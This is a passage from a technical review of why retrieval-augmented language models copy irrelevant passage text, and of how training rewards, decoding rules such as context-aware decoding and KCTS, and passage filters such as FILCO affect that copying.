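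One sample can't establish how often this happens, but other results are consistent with it. Under the rubric, the judging models had to decide which answer gave the reader more of what the question asked for, with no credit for padding. They rated ASC's answers no higher than the original ones, even though ASC's had fewer errors and more supported sentences. The share of the reference answers' key points that the answers covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Some of the new sentences replaced copied ones and so added little content, but others may have been irrelevant to the question.

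Long and colleagues use their similarity measure to filter training candidates for relevance. They report that the fragments their trained model copies are about as similar in meaning to the question as those copied by other models. Such an average can hide an unneeded sentence, particularly one on a related subject. The payment schedule would probably score well because it also concerns lottery winnings in California.

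Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met the same problem when they trained models to answer from memory. They point out that a model could recite one accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question and still score very well on factual accuracy and detail. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore includes a term for relevance:

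reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judging model prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, F is the number that web searches support, and λ and μ are adjustable weights. The first two terms favour extra facts. If each lighthouse sentence makes one supported claim, output A scores 1/2 on the first term and output B scores 2/3, so mentioning the festival is rewarded even when λ is zero. Only the last term can offset this, but it is a single judgement of the whole answer, and one irrelevant sentence in an otherwise good reply may not change it.

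Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others. In their version of Chen and colleagues' model, 36% of the biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. They were able to run only a tenth of the published training steps, so the original model may behave better. Irrelevant claims also inflated the scores of other methods, whose models had no supporting passage to copy from. When the team removed such claims before scoring, factual precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

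ASC's support test could also check relevance when the key evidence is marked, as it is by the programs that generate GEAR's training problems. The checker would compare each sentence with only the key evidence instead of the whole passage. Sentences about the herring festival or the payment schedule would then fail however they were worded.

### Where quotation is the right answer

*Copying Is Not Grounding* exempts applications that need verbatim quotation and notes that plain faithfulness rewards already serve them. Besides the contracts and code mentioned earlier, these include research tools whose users want to see what a source says before relying on it. Readers can easily check a copied sentence by searching for it in the original.

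Copying works best when the passage states the answer outright. Long and colleagues tested their models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions about research abstracts. Training Llama-3.1-8B to copy raised accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6% on questions where the experts who wrote the answer key had readily agreed. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on questions where the experts had to negotiate an answer because the evidence was unclear. The researchers suggest that the abstracts for these questions may have no passage to quote that settles the answer.

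A system that answers only with quotations can still quote text that doesn't answer the question. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a search tool that answers questions with exact extracts from more than 100,000 papers on computational linguistics. It calls the approach "hallucination-free", which is reasonable if a hallucination is text that the source does not contain. The paper also compares the extracts with passages that annotators had marked as answering the question. For its specially trained extractor, 65.4% of the extracted words were in the marked passages, so about a third of what it quoted was text that the annotators had not considered part of the answer. Mistral Small, a general-purpose language model, did worse, with 40.4% of its extracted words in the marked passages.

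## Decoding rules and passage filters

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change the rule for choosing its tokens, or edit a passage before adding it to the prompt.

### Banning strings from the passage

The most direct decoding rule bans every run of n tokens that occurs in the source. *Confused by description*, a question on the forum of the AI software company Hugging Face, quotes the documentation for such an option. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rule called MemFree. At each step, a program checks whether the model's chosen token would complete a banned run. If so, the program tries successively less probable tokens until one passes.

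Suppose the program bans ten-word runs from the lighthouse passage and the model starts to write output B. The first nine words, "It was converted to electric light in 1932. The", are allowed. The tenth, "nearby", would complete a banned run, so the program replaces it, perhaps with "local". The model can then copy "harbour hosts a herring festival every August", which is only seven words long, so the output still mentions the festival with just one word changed.

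A shorter ban would stop that copy but also block correct answers. If the program bans two-word runs, a model that has written "It went electric in" cannot add "1932", because "in 1932" occurs in the passage. The next most probable token might be "1933", which would make the answer false. The problem is worse if the ban counts tokens instead of words, because some models split numbers into single digits. "1932" is then four tokens, so a four-token ban allows "193" but blocks the "2". A five-word ban also rules out the film title *Smokey and the Bandit II* whenever it appears in the passage, even if it is the answer.

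Wei and colleagues tested MemFree on news articles and books that a copyright owner might want kept out of a model's outputs. In one setup, the model received the protected text as a retrieved passage. They found that MemFree reduced reproduction somewhat but could not prevent it entirely. Any long copy is unwanted in that setting, but an answer to a question often needs some of the passage's wording. A program that could identify the distractor sentences could ban copying only those, but it could also delete them from the prompt.

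### Hiding the passage from a confident model

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, tried to interrupt copying by hiding the supplied knowledge for some of the tokens. Their method, DoGe, works as follows for each token:

1. The model computes two sets of probabilities for the next token, one with the knowledge in the prompt and one without it.
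2. A program calculates a confidence score for each set.
3. The program hides the knowledge if the score without it is above zero, or if adding the knowledge would lower the score. Otherwise it shows the knowledge.
4. If the knowledge is hidden, the program samples from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If it is shown, the program re-ranks the four most probable tokens. It favours tokens that draw heavily on the knowledge and penalises those that repeat the reply so far.

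The confidence score is:

confidence = √(p_max ÷ (H + 1)) − γ

p_max is the probability of the most probable token, and γ is a threshold that the developer sets. H is the entropy, −Σ p × log₂ p, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Before subtracting γ, the score is 0.78 if one token has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, and 0.15 if ten tokens are equally probable.

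The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the familiar topics in Wizard of Wikipedia. The model is old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens.

| Decoding | BLEU-1 | Distinct two-word sequences | Faithful to the knowledge | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.1 | 40.3% | 31.5% | 87.0% |
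| Nucleus | 24.9 | 44.6% | 25.3% | 81.5% |
| DoGe | 31.1 | 49.6% | 43.9% | 87.5% |

DoGe's replies were more varied and more faithful to the supplied sentence than those from greedy decoding. GPT-4 judged factual correctness on 200 replies, and DoGe led greedy decoding by only one reply. On unfamiliar topics, nucleus sampling gave slightly more varied replies than DoGe (35.9% against 34.7%).

Hiding the knowledge mainly added variety. Leaving it visible throughout lowered the share of distinct sequences to 45.4% but hardly changed faithfulness. Without the re-ranking scores, faithfulness fell to 31.0%.

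Yang and colleagues also plotted coverage and density, and found that DoGe copied less than FECS, a decoding method that favours text similar to the source. They supplied only the one sentence that suited each reply, so the comparison doesn't test irrelevant copying. On a longer passage, DoGe's rule might even encourage it. DoGe shows the model the passage when the model's confidence is low without it and high with it, then re-ranks the candidate words to favour those that draw on the passage. An irrelevant detail can meet both conditions. After "The nearby harbour hosts a", a model without the passage has little basis for predicting the next word, while a model with it can predict "herring" with near certainty.

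### Searching for supported replies

KCTS, the method for which Choi and colleagues devised K-Copy, checks support while the model writes. The model itself stays fixed, and a trained classifier estimates whether an unfinished reply will be supported by the supplied knowledge. To choose each token, a program explores a tree of possible continuations:

1. It follows the most promising branch so far, judging by the classifier's scores, the model's probabilities and how often it has tried each branch.
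2. It extends that branch with the model's most probable next tokens.
3. The classifier scores the partial reply.
4. The program averages this score into the scores of the earlier tokens on the branch.

After a set number of rounds, the program picks the next token it has visited most often and starts again from there. Every round requires a pass through both the model and the classifier, so the search takes a lot of computation.

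On Wizard of Wikipedia, KCTS raised an automatic groundedness score for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL from 75.7 to 91.8. It also increased copying, raising K-Copy from 37.1% to 51.9%, though this is below the 70% that Choi and colleagues treat as a warning sign. People who read 100 replies marked 17% as unnatural copies, compared with 12% for the unguided model, but they often disagreed about which ones.

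Much of the increase came from the start of the reply. When KCTS guided only the first five tokens and the model finished by ordinary sampling, K-Copy rose by about three quarters of the full increase, to 48.2%. This fits models' tendency to continue a sentence from the prompt once they have reproduced its beginning.

Choi and colleagues trained the classifier on real replies paired with their own knowledge, and on unsupported replies made by swapping in unrelated knowledge or having a model invent an ending. The classifier therefore learned to recognise whether the supplied knowledge supports a reply, and it fully supports a copied sentence about the herring festival. Because the researchers supplied only suitable knowledge, their results do not show how often KCTS would choose a sentence copied from an irrelevant passage.

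### Strengthening the passage's influence

Context-aware decoding (CAD) tackles the opposite problem, a model that ignores its passage. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of a model that reads that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and still answers that it has won two. CAD computes each token's logit with the passage and without it, then combines them:

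new logit = (1 + α) × logit with passage − α × logit without passage

The same formula can be written as:

new logit = logit with passage + α × (logit with passage − logit without passage)

When α is 0, this is ordinary decoding. The bracketed term is how much the passage raised or lowered the token's logit, and a positive α adds more of that change. Shi and colleagues used an α of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions whose passages contradicted what the model had learned. LLaMA-30B's accuracy on such questions rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, and its score on a measure of factual consistency in news summaries rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

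The bracket is also the quantity that Niu and colleagues used to measure contextual entrainment. Since irrelevant words gain logits merely by appearing in the prompt, CAD should increase their gain too. In terms of probability, it multiplies each token's probability by a power of its relative gain, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_new(w) ∝ P(w with passage) × [P(w with passage) ÷ P(w without passage)]^α

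In Niu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, an irrelevant statement raised the average probability of words such as "Ottawa" about 30-fold, but the correct word was still about 140 times as probable. If these averages held for a single question, CAD with an α of 1 would reduce that ratio to about 4.

A smaller α could still make the model start copying at the end of the lighthouse reply. Suppose that after "1932." the model gives a probability of 0.5 to ending the reply and 0.3 to "The", the first word of the festival sentence. Without the passage, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05. Ordinary greedy decoding ends the reply. CAD with an α of 0.5 leaves the score for ending at 0.5 but raises the score for "The" to 0.3 × √6, or 0.73, so the model begins the festival sentence.

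This is an inference from the formula, and the lighthouse probabilities are invented. Shi and colleagues note that CAD has no effect if the passage leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the entrainment experiments suggest that even a random word changes them. If each token gained the average that Liu and Chu measured for whole sentences, an α of 0.5 would add about another 1.01 to its logit.

### Tests with misleading and irrelevant passages

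In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested CAD with two kinds of added text. A *restated* context repeats the correct fact, while their *distractor* context gives a similar but wrong detail, such as a nearby year. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Restated, ordinary decoding | Restated, CAD | Distractor, ordinary decoding | Distractor, CAD |
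|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 60.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 42.8% | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 69.2% | 54.4% | 34.2% | 19.8% |

CAD did badly with distractors, as the inference predicts, but it also did badly when the context contained the right answer. For the 70B model, the loss was larger with restated contexts. Stronger distractor words therefore can't be the only cause of the losses. In one example, the context named Michael Gambon as the second actor to play Dumbledore, but CAD changed the correct answer to Richard Harris, whose name does not appear in the published excerpt of the context.

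Exact matching also rejects a correct answer that contains extra words, so some of these failures may be differences in phrasing. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers by meaning instead, CAD lost 12 to 28 points with distractors and 9 to 25 with restated contexts. The loss was somewhat larger with distractors for all three models, which modestly supports the inference.

Tao and Agrawal's test on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, is closer to ordinary retrieval because the distractor paragraphs appear alongside the key evidence. With only the supporting paragraphs, CAD raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2 points, but with distractors added, the gain fell to 0.4 points. CAD made no difference to the 70B model's accuracy without distractors and lowered it by 11.0 points with them. Ministral gained about the same in both cases, 6.4 points without distractors and 7.0 with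 them.

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why CAD can spoil good answers. In one example, a passage says that the University of Connecticut "owns the two longest winning streaks" and that the longest was 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the women's basketball team had won, Qwen3-8B answered "111" with ordinary sampling and "two" with CAD. "Two" is in the passage but doesn't answer the question. If 111 was already probable without the passage, the passage would have raised its probability only a little, so CAD would have strengthened it less. Across the paper's tests on ordinary passages, CAD did more damage to answers that were already probable without the passage.

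Tao and Agrawal's method chooses between the two sets of probabilities, much as DoGe does. When the two sets agree and the model is confident, it uses the probabilities without the passage. Otherwise it usually uses the ordinary probabilities with the passage, and it combines the two sets as CAD does for only 1% to 2% of tokens. How well it resists distractors is unclear. It scores 66.0% with Llama-3.1-8B in the main results, but only 31% in a separate check on 100 questions, barely above the 29% for ordinary decoding.

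### Contrasting one passage with another

CAD subtracts the predictions the model makes without a passage, but a developer can subtract other predictions instead. Lee and colleagues compared several choices. Random-passage contrast subtracts the predictions for the same question with a passage from a different question. Instructive Decoding subtracts the predictions for the same passage with an instruction to ignore it. The table shows average scores in the main tests and in a version that added passages from four other questions to the prompt.

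| Method | Main tests | Gain over sampling | With unrelated passages | Gain over sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 67.5 | – | 63.3 | – |
| CAD | 70.3 | 2.8 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| Random-passage contrast | 70.2 | 2.7 | 65.8 | 2.5 |
| Instructive Decoding | 70.4 | 2.9 | 66.2 | 2.9 |

The unrelated passages removed nearly all of CAD's advantage, but the other two methods kept theirs. Entrainment could explain the result for Instructive Decoding. Both of its prompts contain the same passages, so a word that becomes more likely merely because it appears in them does so under both prompts, and the subtraction cancels some of that increase. This doesn't explain the result for random-passage contrast, whose second prompt contains different words. The scores measure whether short answers are right, so they cannot show which method copies least.

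Other variants give more weight to relevant documents. According to *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), *Dynamic Contrastive Decoding* increases the influence of documents that seem useful for the current token. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about images. It reports that a contrast using only the top-ranked passage works well when retrieval is good but gets much worse as retrieval deteriorates. Weighting whole documents would not help with the lighthouse page, because the festival and the date are in the same document.

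A contrast aimed at irrelevant copying would subtract the predictions for a prompt with only the distractor text:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit with whole passage − α × logit with distractor text only

Words from the festival sentence would gain in both terms, while "1932" would gain only in the first. Wei and colleagues tested a related subtraction, called reversed CAD, against protected text that a model had memorised. It was effective, but it slowed the model down and risked making its answers less useful. They did not apply it to retrieved passages. To use it against irrelevant copying, a program would first have to find the distractor text.

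Reducing the influence of the whole passage requires no such knowledge. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) criticises CAD and similar methods for assuming the passage is trustworthy, and treats the balance between passage and memory as adjustable. In CAD's formula, an α of −0.5 would halve the change that the passage makes to each logit. This would weaken "herring" but also "1932", which is the same problem that masking attention heads has.

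*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar blend to stop models from reciting memorised books. It limits how far the output may depart from the predictions of a second model trained only on openly licensed text, and it closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. This works because the second model can write fluent prose without the protected books, but a model that isn't given the lighthouse passage can't know the date.

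### Removing distractor text before generation

A filter deletes text from the passage before the main model receives it, so the model cannot copy that text from the prompt, whatever decoding rule the developer uses.

Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a filter called FILCO to pick out useful sentences. To create its training examples, they used questions with known answers and chose one sentence for each by one of three criteria:

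- *String inclusion* picks the first sentence that contains the answer word for word.
- *Lexical overlap* picks the sentence with the highest word-level F1 against the reference answer, if the score is above 0.5. For checking claims, it compares the sentence with the claim instead.
- *Conditional cross-mutual information* (CXMI) picks the sentence that most increases the probability of the reference answer.

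The CXMI score for a sentence t is:

CXMI(t) = P(answer | t, question) ÷ P(answer | question)

This resembles CAD's comparison, but CXMI uses only the probability of the correct answer. The festival sentence would barely raise the probability of "1932", so it would score poorly even though it makes "herring" much more probable. The calculation requires the answer, so it works only on training examples. The filter then learns to produce the chosen sentence from the question and passage alone.

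FILCO shortened prompts by 44% to 64%. With the top search result as the passage, scores rose on all six datasets, by an average of 2.8 points for Flan-T5 and 3.0 for Llama 2. Llama 2 had both the largest gain, 8.6 points on Natural Questions, and the smallest, 0.2 points on TriviaQA. With five retrieved passages on Natural Questions, Flan-T5 scored 47.6% without a filter, 52.9% with a filter that kept or dropped whole passages, and 61.8% with FILCO.

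The filter also removed much unused text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 10.8% of the words in the passages matched words in the human reply before filtering, and 62.9% did afterward. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much their models copied. They also fine-tuned the main model on filtered passages, so their gains may not carry over to a model that isn't fine-tuned.

Selecting the right text is still difficult. Even the trained extractor in *ACL-Verbatim* selected some text that didn't answer the question, so a prompt made from its extracts would contain irrelevant text that a model could copy.

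### When a filter deletes the evidence

A poor filter can do more harm than distractor text. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 scored about 40% with the unfiltered top passage. It scored 44.7% with a filter trained on examples chosen by string inclusion, but only 30.0% with a filter trained on examples chosen by lexical overlap. On TriviaQA, the lexical overlap filter reduced the score from about 58% to 39.0%.

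No criterion suited every task. One claim in the FEVER fact-checking dataset is that people began to domesticate horses around 2000 BCE, and the correct output is "REFUTES". String inclusion keeps nothing, because that word isn't in the passage. Lexical overlap picks a misleading sentence about chariot burials from 2000 BCE, while CXMI picks the sentence that dates domestication to about 3500 BCE. Flan-T5's accuracy on FEVER was 80.9% with string inclusion, 86.4% with lexical overlap and 95.8% with CXMI.

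Even when a filter keeps the right sentence, it can remove the context needed to understand it. From the lighthouse passage, a filter might keep only "It was converted to electric light in 1932." The question makes clear what "it" refers to here, but in a sentence taken from a longer document, the reference could be ambiguous.

Whether a filter improves accuracy depends on how often it keeps the key evidence. Let k be that share, A the accuracy with only the evidence, D the accuracy with distractor text included, and M the accuracy when the evidence is missing. If the filter removes all the distractor text, it helps when:

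k × A + (1 − k) × M > D

In the experiment by Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy is 81.1% without a distractor (A) and 75.2% with a hard one (D). If the model could answer no questions without the evidence, a filter would have to keep the evidence at least 93% of the time to break even. If the model could answer 40% of the questions from memory, 86% would be enough. The filter has less room for error when distractors do less harm. If the distractor lowered accuracy by only one point and the model had no useful memory, the filter would have to keep the evidence almost 99% of the time.

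This calculation leaves out the benefit of a reply without surplus sentences, which some developers might value more than a small loss of accuracy. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) found a related trade-off in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*. When they dropped words from the evidence supplied to a small dialogue model, its replies fitted the conversation better by an automatic measure, but the evidence supported the replies less well. Unlike a good filter, their deletions did not separate useful words from useless ones.

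### What the methods require

| Method | What it requires | Extra computation | What its tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram blocking | Control over decoding | A search for matching strings at each token | Similarity to protected books and news |
| DoGe | Token probabilities and the model's internal values | A second prediction for each token, and re-ranking | Diversity and faithfulness, with a plot of copying against one other method |
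| KCTS | Token probabilities and a trained classifier | Many passes through both models for each token | Support from the knowledge, and copying of suitable knowledge |
| CAD | Token probabilities with and without the passage | 1.18 times as many tokens in Lee and colleagues' tests | Accuracy and faithfulness |
| Random-passage contrast | Token probabilities and an unrelated passage | 2.00 times as many tokens in the same tests | Accuracy |
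| FILCO | A trained filter and, in the published tests, a fine-tuned main model | One filtering pass, then a shorter prompt | Accuracy and overlap with reference answers |

None of these tests measured how often distractor text appeared in a freely written reply. The tests of DoGe and KCTS came closest because they measured copying, but the copied text was suitable for the reply.

In practice, the choice between a decoding rule and a filter may depend on access to the model. Tao and Agrawal could not run CAD or their own method on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary logits. A filter needs only the question and the passage, so developers can use one with any model, even one that returns only its replies.
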